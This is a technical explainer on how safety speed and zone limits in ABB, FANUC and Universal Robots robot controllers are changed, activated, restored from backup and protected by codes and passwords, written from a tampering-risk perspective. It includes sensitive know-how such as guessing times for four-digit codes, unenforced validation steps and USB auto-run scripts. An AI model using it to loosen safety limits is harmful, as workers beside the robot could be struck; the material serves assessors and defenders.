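# Tampering with the safety settings and operating modes of industrial robots

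## Robot safety settings and who can change them

An industrial robot is a motor-driven arm that carries out programmed movements such as welding, stacking or loading a machine. Many of these arms can injure anyone they strike. Factories therefore fence them in and use software to limit how fast an arm may move, where it may reach and, on some models, how hard it may press. These limits are settings that people enter and can later change.

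A robot cell consists of a robot, its tools, its fence and the surrounding equipment. In an example cell, an arm carries metal parts from a conveyor to a milling machine, and the tip of its tool may move at up to 1,500 mm/s. Workers may enter a zone along one side to collect finished parts, and the tool is limited to 250 mm/s there. A fence with a gate closes off the rest. The lower limit exists only as an entry in the robot's controller. If someone changes it to 1,500 mm/s, the cell looks the same, but the worker now shares the zone with a tool that may move six times as fast, needs a longer distance to stop and strikes harder.

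### Two controllers in one cabinet

The cabinet that drives the arm holds two controllers. The *main controller* runs the robot's program and plans its motion. It is not safety-rated, so no one may rely on it to protect a person. The *safety controller* checks the motion against stored limits and stops the robot when the arm exceeds one. ABB's *Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025) describes such a safety controller, whose checks the Swiss-Swedish company sells under the name SafeMove. FANUC's *Dual Check Safety Function Operator's Manual* (2012) covers the Japanese company's counterpart, Dual Check Safety (DCS). Universal Robots, a Danish maker of arms that often work beside people, also builds safety limits into its controllers.

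In the example cell, an ABB arm would seldom exceed the 250 mm/s limit, because a planning aid called SafeMove Assistant reads the active limits and slows the tool before it enters the zone. By default, it slows the tool to 96% of the limit, or 240 mm/s. ABB warns that this aid is not a safety function. If it fails, the tool enters the zone too fast and the safety controller stops the arm.

To enforce the configured limits, the safety controller must track the arm's position itself. ABB's main controller calculates the target position for each motor and sends it simultaneously to the motor drives and the safety controller. The drives report back each motor's actual position. The safety controller first compares the target and actual positions, and a gap beyond a permitted lag indicates a fault in the drives. It then compares the robot's position and speed with the configured limits. Two processors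 make these calculations in parallel, and their results must always match, because a defect in a single processor could go undetected. For example, it could keep reporting a speed of 200 mm/s while the tool moved at 900 mm/s.

FANUC describes much the same arrangement, in which two independent processors check the speed and position of the motors and cross-check each other's data. They cut motor power through two independent channels, so one failed switch cannot keep the motors powered. Periodic self-tests look for hidden defects before a second one occurs. FANUC America advertises on its product page, *FANUC Dual Check Safety (DCS)*, that these checks need no external sensors because the sensors inside the motors supply the data.

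Those sensors measure only the robot, so a cell also needs light barriers, laser scanners, pressure mats or gate switches to detect people. A *safety PLC*, a separate safety-rated programmable controller, commonly links these devices to the robot. When someone opens the gate in the example cell, the safety PLC passes the signal to the safety controller, which stops the arm.

Signals of this kind can also switch a limit on and off. FANUC gives the example of a cell in which a robot carries workpieces from the operator's side to a stand at the back. The speed limit applies only while someone stands on a safety mat. It takes effect after a short delay, because an arm still moving at full speed when the limit took effect would stop and the line would lose time. On ABB controllers, a zero on the signal line activates a check, so a dead line switches the limit on. The safety PLC therefore deserves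 as much care as the robot, because a change there can alter when the limit applies even if the limit stays at 250.

The *safety configuration* is the stored set of limits, zones, tool data, signals and stop reactions that the safety controller enforces. For the example cell, it contains the corners of the worker's zone, the limit of 250, the dimensions of the tool, any signal that activates the limit, and the reaction when the arm exceeds it. The reactions ABB offers are an immediate cut of motor power, a controlled stop along the programmed path, and an output signal without a stop. ABB's speed check covers the tip of the tool, the elbow of the arm and up to eight other points that the person configuring it places on the tool.

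So a limit can become looser even if its number stays the same. A smaller zone would loosen it, and so would entering a tool as shorter than it is, because the safety controller would then calculate the speed of the wrong point. ABB cautions that the tool in the safety configuration must match the tool in the robot's program. From here on, "loosening a limit" covers all such changes.

### What a performance level grades

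Robot makers describe their safety controllers with two terms from ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. The *category* describes how the system's design handles faults. The *performance level* (PL) grades how reliably a safety function works despite faults, from a (lowest) to e (highest). ABB and FANUC both rate their position and speed checks at Category 3 and PL d.

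ABB interprets Category 3 to mean that no single fault may cause the loss of the safety function. Where reasonably practicable, the system must detect the fault by the next time the function is needed. The robot must stay in a safe state until someone corrects the fault, and the system must detect all reasonably foreseeable faults. Systems usually meet these requirements by using two channels.

FANUC puts the probability of a dangerous failure below 8.76 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or less than one chance in 1,300 per year for a controller that runs all year. That is good, but some hazards call for a higher rating. FANUC rates its emergency stop one grade higher, at PL e, and ABB warns that work beneath an unbalanced axis, which gravity could pull down, may require PL e, which SafeMove does not provide.

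All these demands concern faults: a sensor that fails, a processor that miscalculates, a contact that sticks. The grade does not measure resistance to a person or program that deliberately writes a different limit. If someone replaces 250 mm/s with 1,500 mm/s and the safety controller accepts the new configuration, no fault has occurred. Both processors correctly check against the new limit and accept a tool moving at 1,200 mm/s beside the worker. The planning aid does not catch the change either, because it takes its limits from the same configuration.

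The manufacturers' warnings support this, although they are about mistakes, not tampering. FANUC states that an incorrect setting stops the safety function from working correctly and that serious injury could result. ABB states that no one can rely on a configuration for personal safety without adequate validation. Certification does not remove the risk. The Swedish institute RISE assessed the safety functions and software that ABB builds into the controller, but such an assessment cannot cover a value that someone enters at a factory years later.

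In ABB's design, the drives report the actual motor positions to the safety controller through the main controller, separately from the commanded positions. Category 3 covers what a single fault on that path could do. It does not address the security question of whether hostile software on the main controller could tamper with the values.

### Who sets, tests and edits the limits

The manufacturer supplies the safety controller and the checks it can perform, and others set the values. According to ABB, a newly installed system has an empty safety configuration and no active safety functions.

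The figures come from the *integrator*, the company (or sometimes the plant's own engineering department) that combines arm, tool, fence and safety PLC into a working cell. ABB makes the integrator responsible for assessing the risks of the final application, and that assessment determines the borders of the worker's zone and the 250 mm/s figure. ABB recommends that the integrator describe the robot and its tools, assign the signals, draw the zones and attach a check to each, then load the whole configuration onto the safety controller and do a restart.

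The next step is *validation*, a documented test on the real robot that each safety function works as intended. For a speed-limited zone, ABB has the tester first turn off SafeMove Assistant, which would otherwise slow the arm and keep it from exceeding the limit. The tester then runs a program that drives the tool into the zone at a speed allowed only outside it, and the check must trigger at the border. ABB asks for at least two crossings on every face of the zone, including the floor and ceiling. A safety technician signs the report, and the responsible safety user approves the result and locks the configuration. ABB makes the robot's owner, who may be neither the maker nor the integrator, responsible for carrying out the validation.

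After that, according to ABB, the configuration normally stays the same until the robot gets a different purpose. But ABB also says that when someone replaces the tool or a part of the robot, or rebuilds the cell in any way, the person responsible for safety must judge whether the configuration needs an update and a new validation. The *plant technician*, who maintains the robot and adapts it to new work, often makes the edit. FANUC separates this role from that of the operator, who starts programs and may not work inside the safeguarded space.

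Some of these edits loosen a limit for good reasons. In *Detailed Introduction to Dual Check Safety (DCS) in Robotic Work Cells*, Futrell (2024) advises programmers whose robot keeps running into a DCS zone to change the program, and to consider redefining the zone if it prevents the robot from doing its job. A relaxed limit is therefore not by itself evidence of tampering, and anyone who reviews a change has to ask why somebody made it.

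Integrators and technicians change safety settings with either a *teach pendant*, the handheld unit for programming and moving the robot, or a PC running the maker's engineering software. ABB's PC program, RobotStudio, offers the full range of safety settings, while an app on the pendant covers some of them for a few robot models. FANUC's manual mainly describes using menus on the pendant, although some network safety data must come from the safety PLC's configuration software. Both makers restrict who may activate a new configuration. On ABB's system, anyone may draft or view a configuration, but only a user with a specific right may load it into the controller.

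### Four levels of access

How far someone could get in changing the 250 mm/s depends on where they start. Four starting positions cover the cases of interest.

| Access level | What it allows | Who or what might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Motion commands only | Sending positions and speeds for the main controller to carry out | A camera system that chooses where to grip; an AI model that outputs movements |
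| Control of the main controller | Changing the robot's programs, files and ordinary settings | A robot programmer; a remote maintenance service; malware |
| Engineering tools with valid safety credentials | Preparing a safety configuration and loading it as the integrator would | The integrator; an authorised technician; a software agent working under their account |
| Physical access | Reaching the cabinet, the teach pendant, the switches and the wiring | Anyone who can walk up to the robot |

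A higher level does not always include the access of the levels below it. A visitor on the factory floor may be able to reach the cabinet but know no passwords, and an engineer in another country may know every password but be unable to turn a key. The levels also do not distinguish between people by intent, so a careless technician and an intruder using a stolen account can have the same level. An *AI controller*, meaning an AI system that directs the robot, could have any of the first three levels, depending on whether its owner lets it choose motions, write programs or operate the engineering tools.

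*Configuration access* means the ability to write a new safety configuration. Valid credentials give someone this ability by design, but a software flaw could also give it to someone who controls only the main controller.

For each level, the questions are whether someone who starts there can loosen a limit, whether the change takes effect, and who would find out. A new figure in a file on an engineering PC has no effect on the arm until the safety controller loads it, and a change that does take effect may leave no visible trace in the cell. If the robot's program commands only 240 mm/s in the worker's zone, the arm keeps moving at that speed after the limit is raised to 1,500 mm/s. It speeds up only when a new program, a programming error or an AI controller commands a higher speed.

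## How a changed setting takes effect in ABB, FANUC and Universal Robots controllers

Suppose a technician raises the tool's speed limit in the worker's zone of the example cell from 250 mm/s to 1,500 mm/s. On all three makes of robot, the old limit stays in force until someone with the required password or user right passes the change to the safety controller and the controller restarts. The makes differ in what happens before the restart, in how they treat an untested change, and most of all in how a restored backup can affect the limit.

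### ABB: write, restart, validate, lock

A technician normally edits an ABB safety configuration in RobotStudio. ABB calls the version on the PC the "local configuration" and the version in the safety controller the "controller configuration". If the technician reads the controller configuration into RobotStudio and changes a setting from 250 to 1,500, only the local configuration changes, and the safety controller still enforces 250.

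The technician then uses RobotStudio to write the local configuration to the controller. RobotStudio first displays a report that lists all the parameters and includes a floor plan with the robot and its zones, and the technician can still cancel at this stage. ABB recommends printing the report because whoever validates the configuration will need it. RobotStudio then prompts the technician to restart the controller, and the new configuration becomes active after the restart.

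ABB's procedure is written for a technician who restarts the controller at once. If they do not, the old limit presumably stays in force until the next restart, which may happen days later and be done by someone who doesn't know about the change. Anyone reconstructing an accident should therefore find out both when someone wrote the configuration and when the controller next restarted.

Writing a configuration file to the controller replaces the whole configuration, not just the edited value. A file based on last year's version would therefore also undo every change colleagues have made since. A technician can catch this before writing by using RobotStudio's comparison tool to check the file against the controller's current configuration.

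The speed limit listed for a single zone can also mislead a reviewer, because ABB lets zones overlap. Each zone has a low, normal or high priority, and where two overlap, the higher-priority zone sets the speed limit. ABB suggests a slow, low-priority zone that covers the whole cell, with high-priority zones where the robot may move fast. If one of these fast zones overlapped the worker's zone, the tool could exceed 250 mm/s there even though the worker's zone was still listed at 250 mm/s. The floor plan helps a reviewer spot the overlap because it shows the zones together.

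After the restart, the safety controller checks the tool's speed against the 1,500 mm/s limit and orders a stop within 4 milliseconds if the tool exceeds it. A tool moving at 1,500 mm/s travels 6 mm in that time, and the arm then needs further distance to stop. ABB warns that braking starts only after the violation, so an integrator who placed the borders for a slow tool may have to move them for a fast one.

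The safety controller stores the configuration and enforces it. ABB counts the safety controller as part of the main computer in the cabinet, so the "two controllers" are two functions with different safety ratings and may not be separate boxes.

For four models that ABB builds for work beside people, the technician can use an app on the teach pendant instead. The technician follows the same order: edit the configuration, save and sign the report, apply the configuration and restart the controller. The app also offers templates with one or two zones for a typical small tool. ABB tells users to check that a template suits their application and to validate it like any other configuration.

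Two check boxes on the pendant record the validation and approval that follow the restart. The safety technician sets the configuration to *Validated*, and the person responsible for safety then sets it to *Locked*, each using a separate user right. A tick in either box is a person's declaration and does not prove that anyone drove the tool across the border of the zone.

ABB tells users to validate and lock a configuration before they run the robot in automatic mode, but the controller does not enforce this. If the configuration is still unlocked, a warning message appears, but ABB does not mention the robot stopping. Production can therefore run with the 1,500 mm/s limit in effect before anyone has tested it.

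The lock protects the safety configuration against one kind of reset. An integrator can deliver safety settings in an add-in, a software package that extends the robot's system software. If the integrator has enabled this option, a restart that resets the programs and system parameters replaces an unlocked safety configuration with the add-in's version but keeps a locked one. Without the option, ABB's restart modes don't change the safety configuration, whether or not it is locked.

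The lock mainly shows that someone approved the configuration, and does not appear to prevent anyone from writing a new one. ABB's loading procedure has no step for unlocking the old configuration, and it requires the right to load configurations, not the right to lock them. ABB also gives no unlocking step for a reset to factory settings, which clears all user settings, or for deleting the installed system, which also deletes its safety configurations. ABB advises plants to let only the safety user administer installed systems. It is therefore the user right that keeps an unauthorised person from entering 1,500.

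Plants with many robots often start from a shared basic configuration. ABB lets users place parts of it in up to ten protected groups, which RobotStudio marks with a padlock. This protection guards only against accidental changes, because a user can remove it in RobotStudio, but removing it changes the group's checksum. After a change, ABB requires a new validation only for the groups that differ and recommends at least a visual check of the result.

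A new configuration requires a restart, so ABB lists the right to restart the controller remotely among those a person needs to configure it from RobotStudio. Someone with the necessary rights can therefore send the 1,500 mm/s limit and put it into effect over the connection between the PC and the robot. The Validated and Locked boxes are on the pendant, but the robot can run in automatic mode without them being ticked.

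### FANUC: two sets of parameters

FANUC controllers store two sets of safety values, the *setting parameters* and the *DCS parameters*. The safety functions use the DCS parameters, which the controller keeps in a separate area of memory and checks for corruption. Users cannot edit the DCS parameters directly, so a technician changes the setting parameters and then copies them across with an operation that FANUC calls "Apply to DCS parameter".

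In the example cell, the technician opens the zone's speed check on the pendant, confirms at a prompt that they want to change the setting, and enters 1,500. The menu can be edited only while the pendant's enable switch is on. The setting parameter is now 1,500, but the DCS parameter is still 250. Because the two sets of parameters differ, the controller marks the check as changed in its overview menu and raises an alarm, SYST-212. While the alarm is active, nobody can jog the robot (move it with the keys on the pendant).

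FANUC cautions that this alarm is not a safety function. It is meant to guide the technician to the apply operation, and in some situations a person can clear it without applying anything. FANUC documents one such situation in T1, its manual mode at reduced speed, where a technician setting up a zone can suppress the alarm for as long as they hold down two keys, to jog the arm and check the zone.

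Clearing the alarm does not loosen the limit. Modified values take effect only after the apply operation and a power cycle, so the tool in the example stays at 250 mm/s. An unapplied change is more dangerous when it tightens a limit. Suppose the zone had always allowed 1,500 mm/s and, after a near miss, a technician entered 250 but never applied it. The settings menu would show 250 while the safety controller still allowed 1,500. The only reminders would be the mark in the overview menu and an alarm that FANUC says nobody should rely on for safety. The limit in force can be read from the DCS parameters but not from the settings menu.

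The technician enters a code number to apply the change. If a setting is invalid, for example because it refers to a coordinate system that does not exist, the controller opens the menu page with the error. Otherwise it copies the setting parameters and opens a verify screen. One view lists every DCS parameter, and another lists only those that have changed since the last verification, so a technician who expects one change can check for others. The screen shows the DCS parameters as they are after the copy, so the technician can spot a copying error as well as a typing error.

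The new values have already been copied to the DCS parameters when the verify screen appears. If the technician answers "OK", the controller records that they have verified the values. "QUIT" leaves the new values in place without verification rather than cancelling the change, and another alarm appears, requiring a second apply operation. A technician who notices 1,500 on the screen and wants 250 back has to correct the setting and apply it again.

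The new limit takes effect only after the technician switches the controller off and on. Until then, the controller displays another alarm, SYST-290, to show that a restart is needed. After the restart, FANUC requires a test of the changed function on the robot, and it supplies checklists for the different functions. The "OK" shows only that someone confirmed the figures on a screen.

The controller also records each "OK". It normally keeps text reports of the three most recent verified changes, and newer controllers can keep up to 21. It can also report its current DCS parameters. A reviewer can export these reports with a backup or read them over a network by file transfer, without changing the settings.

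Some values that affect safety lie outside the DCS menus. The most important are the *mastering parameters*, which relate each motor's position to the real angle of its joint. The main controller uses them to move the arm, and the safety functions use them to calculate where the arm is. An error in them would shift the calculated position of the tool, so the tool would cross the border of the worker's zone at the wrong place. The safety functions therefore keep using the old parameters after a change until someone applies the new ones.

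This arrangement can interfere with maintenance. If a technician disconnects a motor's battery cable, they have to master the robot again. Until they apply the new data, the position checks may raise alarms, so FANUC advises disabling those checks during the work. An ordinary repair can therefore include switching off a safety check, and a reviewer should confirm that the technician switched it back on.

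Some other values do not go through the apply operation. When a FANUC controller exchanges safety signals with a safety PLC over DeviceNet or EtherNet/IP, the PLC's configuration software sets some of the robot's parameters over the same network, such as the number that identifies the robot's safety connection. Reviewing only the FANUC menus would therefore miss some of the cell's safety settings.

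### Universal Robots: unlock, apply, restart

Universal Robots' operator software is called PolyScope, and its two generations are PolyScope 5 and the newer PolyScope X. The company's *UR5e User Manual* (2022), which covers the UR5e arm with PolyScope 5, describes two sets of safety limits, one for Normal mode and one for Reduced mode. An integrator could reproduce the example cell by setting speed limits of 1,500 mm/s in Normal mode and 250 mm/s in Reduced mode, and placing a *trigger plane*, a boundary that exists only in software, at the edge of the worker's zone. The robot switches to Reduced mode when it crosses the plane.

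A signal from a scanner or a safety PLC can also switch the arm to Reduced mode. The arm then slows down, and Universal Robots guarantees that it is within the Reduced-mode limits less than half a second after the signal. If the arm still exceeds a limit, the safety system cuts the motor power. A technician would loosen the limit in this cell by raising the Reduced-mode figure to 1,500 in the safety settings. Two other changes to those settings would expose the worker in the same way: moving the trigger plane or, where the mode depends on a signal, removing the signal's assignment.

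In PolyScope 5, the technician unlocks the safety settings under the Installation tab with the safety password, then changes the value. A dialog then offers to apply the change and restart. PolyScope X has the settings under the Application tab. According to Universal Robots' *Preparing the Robot Safety Settings*, the technician unlocks the speed limit, enters the new value, applies it and confirms the restart in a dialog. The PolyScope X procedure ends there, with no later status like ABB's Validated or Locked. The integrator still has to test the new limit, but must keep the evidence of the test elsewhere.

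According to Universal Robots' *Safety Configuration*, anyone at a PolyScope X screen can see the robot's limits but cannot change them until the safety settings are unlocked. Unlocking opens all the safety settings at once, so a technician who wants to correct one speed can also change everything else in the safety menu. Leaving the menu locks all the settings again. In PolyScope X, "locked" means that nobody can edit the settings on the screen without the password, whereas ABB's Locked status records that someone approved the configuration.

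PolyScope 5 also has a smaller version of FANUC's two sets of values. A programmer can define an ordinary Home position, to which the arm returns between tasks. The safety settings contain a separate Safe Home position, and the robot can send a safety signal when the arm is standing still there. Editing Home does not change Safe Home. To make them match, a technician has to unlock the safety settings, copy the new position across, apply it and restart. While the two differ, programs cannot use the Home position, because PolyScope treats that step as undefined.

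Users edit the limits in PolyScope, and the safety controller, which Universal Robots calls the *safety system*, enforces them. The safety controller does not depend on the pendant. According to the 2022 manual, owners may run the robot with the pendant removed and without PolyScope as the programming interface, once they have changed a hardware setting protected by the safety password. The emergency stop button on a detached pendant no longer works, so the owner must define another source for the emergency stop and take the pendant away from the robot. An applied change to the limits requires a restart, so the safety controller presumably uses the old values until then.

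It is less clear for Universal Robots than for ABB how much of this someone could do over a network. According to Universal Robots' *Cybersecurity Threat Assessment*, the company delivers its PolyScope X robots with network services switched off. From version 10.14, the software also blocks incoming web traffic until an administrator allows it. An administrator might do so to enable web access to PolyScope, but the assessment does not settle whether someone who connects this way can reach the safety settings. The safety password is separate from the administrator's password, so being able to open the robot to the network is not enough to unlock the limits.

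### What a backup, a restore or an upgrade can change

A backup preserves the safety values in force when it was made. Suppose the integrator of the example cell first planned it without a worker's zone, made a backup, and added the 250 mm/s limit a month later. If a disk fails two years later and a technician happens to restore that backup, the old limit of 1,500 mm/s could return without anyone intending it. An intruder could also use the file to loosen the limit deliberately. Both cases depend on whether the restore reaches the safety controller and who has to confirm it.

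On ABB controllers, every system backup includes the safety configuration, but restoring a backup leaves the current safety configuration in place unless the technician selects an option to include the safety settings. RobotStudio can also restore the safety configuration separately. It loads the file without opening it for editing, and the new configuration requires a restart.

ABB does not ask for a new validation or a new safety report after such a restore, because the restored configuration is identical to the saved one. This is reasonable when a plant replaces a broken part and loads last night's backup. But if the backup is older than the last change to the cell, the restored configuration may differ from the one that was protecting workers before the restore. ABB's procedure for moving to a new system also keeps a configuration locked if it was locked in the old system. A Locked status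 after a restore therefore does not show that the limits suit the cell as it is now. The technician should compare the restored configuration with the latest signed report before anyone enters the zone.

On FANUC controllers, anyone who can load backup files can restore the setting parameters without a code number, but the restore does not change the DCS parameters, which are the ones in force. If the two sets differ, the controller displays SYST-212, and someone who knows the code number has to apply the restored values, check the verify screen and cycle the power. In the example, the old backup would put 1,500 in the settings menu while the safety controller kept using 250.

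However, FANUC warns that the system will not work if an operator who does not know the code number restores different values. Someone with access to the files but not the code could therefore stop production this way, but could not speed up the tool. The backup also leaves out the data that the safety PLC's software has set in the robot, so someone must set that data again from the software.

A FANUC technician can also restore an *image*, a complete copy of the controller's memory. If the safety values in the image differ from the current ones, the controller displays a prompt at startup about whether to initialise the DCS parameters. The normal answer is no, and the controller then keeps the current DCS parameters and raises alarms until someone applies the values from the image. If the answer is yes, the controller initialises all the DCS parameters, and someone with the code number has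 to apply the settings again. If the controller's current software has no DCS options, it initialises the parameters without a prompt.

ABB's approach lets a person with the necessary rights recover quickly, but it depends on that person choosing the right file. FANUC's approach requires a person to confirm any difference before it takes effect. This protects better against a stale or altered backup, provided that the person reads the verify screen and does not just press "OK" to clear the alarm.

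A factory reset is more drastic than a restore. It leaves an ABB safety controller with an empty configuration, so the worker's zone and its limit disappear until someone loads a configuration again. ABB intends the reset for rare cases, such as when an incompatible configuration prevents the safety controller from accepting another. Afterwards, the technician has to synchronise the safety controller with the robot's real position and then load and validate a configuration.

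When someone upgrades RobotWare, ABB's system software, with the standard installation function, the controller keeps the safety configuration unchanged and locks it automatically. But ABB states elsewhere in the same manual that a new version of the safety controller's own software always requires an updated configuration and a new validation. After an upgrade that includes such a version, the pendant could therefore show Locked before anyone has done the validation tests. Older software cannot use a configuration from a newer system, and configurations from controllers with one model of main computer do not load on controllers with another.

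For Universal Robots, the *Cybersecurity Threat Assessment* discusses upgrades mainly as a network issue. An administrator password protects the software update screen, and the company tells owners to check the setting for incoming web traffic after upgrading to version 10.14 or later. The assessment does not explain how restoring a backup affects the safety limits. An assessor can test this on an isolated robot with nobody near it by recording the limits, restoring a backup that contains a known different value, and checking whether PolyScope prompts for the safety password before the new value takes effect.

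The table compares how the 1,500 mm/s limit would reach each safety controller.

| | ABB | FANUC | Universal Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where people edit it | RobotStudio on a PC; an app on the pendant for four models | DCS menus on the pendant | Safety settings in PolyScope 5 or PolyScope X |
| Where the system stores it | In the safety controller | In the DCS parameters, apart from the editable setting parameters | In the safety settings, which PolyScope 5 groups under Installation; the safety system enforces them |
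| What brings it into use | Writing the configuration, then a restart | The apply operation with a code number, then a power cycle | Unlocking and applying, then a restart |
| Restart needed | Yes | Yes, by switching the power off and on | Yes |
| Possible over a network | Yes, from RobotStudio, with rights to load the configuration and restart remotely | FANUC describes the apply operation as a step at the pendant; PLC software sets some connection data over the network | Unclear; PolyScope X offers web access if an administrator allows it, but its reach into the safety settings is not documented |

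## Passwords, user rights and physical presence

To raise the speed limit in the worker's zone from 250 mm/s to 1,500 mm/s, a person needs permission to send the new value to the safety controller. ABB links this permission to user accounts. FANUC requires a four-digit code, and Universal Robots requires a password reserved for safety settings.

A specification shared by four industrial standards bodies (FieldComm Group, 2025) distinguishes *authentication*, which establishes who someone is, from *authorisation*, which determines what they may do. Logging in to a personal ABB account covers both. A FANUC code or a Universal Robots password covers only authorisation, because it gives the same permission to anyone who knows it, without identifying them.

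### ABB's named rights

An administrator of an ABB controller gives each user account a set of rights. The most important one for the speed limit is Safety Services, which, according to ABB, lets a user load a safety configuration, mark it as Validated and change the mode of the safety controller. One of those modes, meant for servicing, suspends the safety controller's checks while the robot is in manual mode. A technician given Safety Services to load configurations can therefore also suspend the checks without loading anything.

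Anyone may draft a configuration in RobotStudio, but the teach pendant app requires the Safety Services right even for editing. To load a configuration from RobotStudio, a technician needs several other rights as well. ABB gives an example with four roles (service technician or line builder, safety responsible, safety operator and supervisor) and separately lists rights that operators and other regular users should not have.

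| Right | What it is for | Roles that hold it in ABB's example | On ABB's list of rights to withhold from regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Services | Loading a configuration, marking it Validated, changing the safety controller's mode | Two of four | Yes |
| Lock Safety Controller Configuration | Marking a configuration Locked | One of four | Yes |
| Write access to controller | Writing a safety configuration to the controller | Not in the example | Yes |
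| Program debug | Requesting write access from RobotStudio | Two of four | No |
| Remote restart | Restarting the controller from RobotStudio | Two of four | No |

The list of rights to withhold has three more entries, one of which concerns the mode selector. Another, Commissioning mode, lets a user override selected stop signals before the safety PLC is connected. ABB warns that this compromises safety, although the robot cannot move in automatic operation while the override is on. The third, Manage UAS settings, controls user accounts. Someone who holds it could presumably give Safety Services to any account, including their own, so it needs at least as much protection as the safety rights. ABB recommends that one administrator hold it. ABB also lists the Default User account among the regular users, so a plant should check that account's rights as well as those of the accounts it created.

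*Separation of duties* means giving the right to make a change and the right to approve it to different people. On an ABB controller, one person with the Safety Services right can load the 1,500 mm/s limit and mark it Validated without having tested anything. Only the Locked status requires another right, which ABB intends for the person responsible for safety. But the robot can run in automatic mode with an unlocked configuration, so the second person cannot hold up the change by refusing to approve it. The separation only lets a reviewer see that the configuration was not locked. If a small plant gives both rights to one engineer, that engineer can also lock the configuration, and the reviewer cannot tell from its status that no second person approved it.

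### FANUC's code numbers

A FANUC controller asks for a code when someone applies changed settings to the DCS parameters. The *master code* authorises any change. FANUC also lets the owner define three *local codes*, each limited to one area:

- Position/Speed Check covers the speed limits and zones.
- Base covers the robot's setup data, the mastering parameters and most of the safety network connections.
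- I/O Connect covers the logic that links safety signals, along with some functions of the teach pendant.

A new controller has no local codes, so every change requires the master code. Once the local codes exist, a change that affects two areas requires either the master code or both local codes.

The separate codes let a plant divide the work by subject. An electrician who maintains the gate signals can have the I/O Connect code without being able to edit the speed limit. However, a person with any one of the three codes could loosen the limit in the example cell, because the signal logic and the mastering parameters affect when and where it applies. A plant should therefore guard the Base and I/O Connect codes as carefully as the one for speed. The person who enters a code can also confirm the changed values on the verify screen, so the codes do not ensure that a second person approves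 the change.

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible combinations, so a single random guess at the master code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. For a change to the speed limit, the chance rises to 2 in 10,000 if the plant has defined a different Position/Speed Check code, because either code works.

The protection that gives depends on how fast someone can guess. A person who needs five seconds per attempt would take almost 14 hours to try every combination, and about seven hours on average to find the right one. Somebody would probably notice them at the pendant. A program that could submit ten codes per second would finish in under 17 minutes. FANUC's instructions for the apply operation mention no limit on wrong attempts, so an assessor should ask whether there is one. A lockout after five attempts would limit the chance of guessing a random master code to 1 in 2,000, however fast the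 guesses came.

Codes that people choose themselves are often easier to guess. If a technician picks a year between 1950 and 2026, only 77 combinations remain, and a person could try them all by hand in under seven minutes.

FANUC's manual does not make clear whether software can submit a code. It describes a person answering a prompt on the teach pendant, and it also covers a tablet interface with its own apply operation. The pendant procedure includes no command or network service through which a program could enter the code. FANUC asks readers to assume that any operation the manual does not explicitly describe is "not possible". That rule is sensible for someone operating a robot, but it does not establish what the software would accept from an intruder.

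On FANUC controllers, the owner can also enable a setting that lets users at chosen levels of the ordinary password system apply changes without entering the master code. This can improve accountability if each technician has a personal login, but the strength of the protection then depends on those logins and on whoever assigns the levels. An assessor who finds a well-chosen master code should still check whether this setting is on and which levels have the permission.

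### Universal Robots' three passwords

PolyScope X has separate Admin, Operational Mode and Safety passwords. Universal Robots says they protect separate areas, so that someone who gets past one layer of security does not gain unrestricted access.

The Admin password protects network settings, software updates, network services and the management of URCaps, which are add-on programs for the robot. The Operational Mode password protects the choice of operating mode, and separate modes keep people from modifying a program while it runs automatically. The Safety password unlocks the safety settings, including the 250 mm/s limit. A safety engineer can therefore change the limit without being able to open the robot to the network. But anyone who knows the Safety password can make and apply a change alone.

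Universal Robots tells owners to replace the default password with a strong one before they connect the robot to any network. Its checklist for PolyScope 5, *Secure setup of UR cobots*, explains that anyone can find the default passwords of specific equipment with a web search and use them to gain full administrative access. The steps in the checklist change the Admin password but not the Safety password, so an assessor should ask about each one separately.

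Neither PolyScope 5 nor PolyScope X offers a way to recover a lost password. An intruder therefore cannot exploit password recovery, but staff have a reason to keep the password within easy reach. Writing it on a note stuck to the pendant would defeat the password's purpose. Universal Robots advises owners to write the password down and store it securely.

### Who has to be at the robot

A password can leak to someone far from the robot. If a change also requires operating a switch by hand, that person must travel to the site or find a helper there. The three makes differ widely in how much of this protection they provide.

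FANUC's normal procedure requires the most physical presence. The technician turns on the pendant's enable switch to edit the limit, enters the code, checks the values on the screen and switches the controller off and on. The enable switch is required for editing in the menus, but restoring a backup can change the same setting parameters without it, and FANUC does not state that the switch must be on for the apply operation. The person who restarts the controller doesn't need to know about the change. FANUC lists turning the controller on and off among the operator's ordinary tasks, so an operator starting the Monday shift could put a limit changed on Friday into effect. Entering the code and checking the values are the steps that require a person who understands the change.

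On a Universal Robots arm, the technician confirms the restart on a screen. This shows that someone is at the robot only if the screen is also at the robot. It is unclear whether PolyScope X's optional web access includes the safety settings, and while that remains unclear, an assessor should not count the confirmation as a physical barrier.

ABB documents a way to set the limit from a networked PC with nobody at the robot, so the login is the only protection before the limit takes effect. A plant could restore part of the physical barrier by withholding the Remote restart right from accounts that don't need it. The new configuration should then stay inactive until someone restarts the controller another way, though even a routine restart would activate it.

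A physical key can give more protection than a switch that staff operate every day. ABB uses one in a different product, the AC 800M High Integrity controller, which supervises industrial processes such as those in chemical plants. ABB states in a security advisory that some flaws in related licensing software could affect safety functions under certain conditions. An attack using these flaws fails if the controller's Access Enable key is off and the safety variables have suitably restrictive access settings. Software cannot turn the key, so the protection holds even if an intruder controls the engineering PC. The loading procedure for SafeMove includes no such key.

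Being physically at the robot also does not prove that a person is authorized to change it. PolyScope 5 has a function called Magic Files that can automatically run a script when someone inserts a USB drive. Universal Robots says these scripts have unrestricted privileges to make system changes, and advises owners to disable the function when they are not using it. The company does not say whether a script could alter the safety limits. If the function is on, a visitor with a moment at the robot can run software on it. Universal Robots' *Cybersecurity Requirements* therefore asks owners to control who can reach the robot, for example with door locks and badge systems.

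### Defaults, shared codes and stored credentials

An intruder with a valid password does not need a software flaw. Most of the practical weaknesses come from how plants choose, share and store credentials. These weaknesses can give an intruder the same access as an authorised technician, whether the intruder already controls the main controller or has no access at all.

Unchanged default passwords are the simplest case. FANUC prints the default master code in its manual and warns owners to change it to stop unauthorised people altering the DCS parameters. On ABB's user forum, in a thread titled *How to configure UAS on OmniCore controller?*, a user who could not edit user accounts asked for the default passwords after failing to find them in the manual. Another user posted an administrator's login, and the first reported that it solved the problem. Leaving a default password out of the manual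 therefore does little to keep it secret. Anyone who can edit accounts may also be able to grant Safety Services. Researchers have also found credentials in industrial robots that are built permanently into the maker's software, so owners cannot change them.

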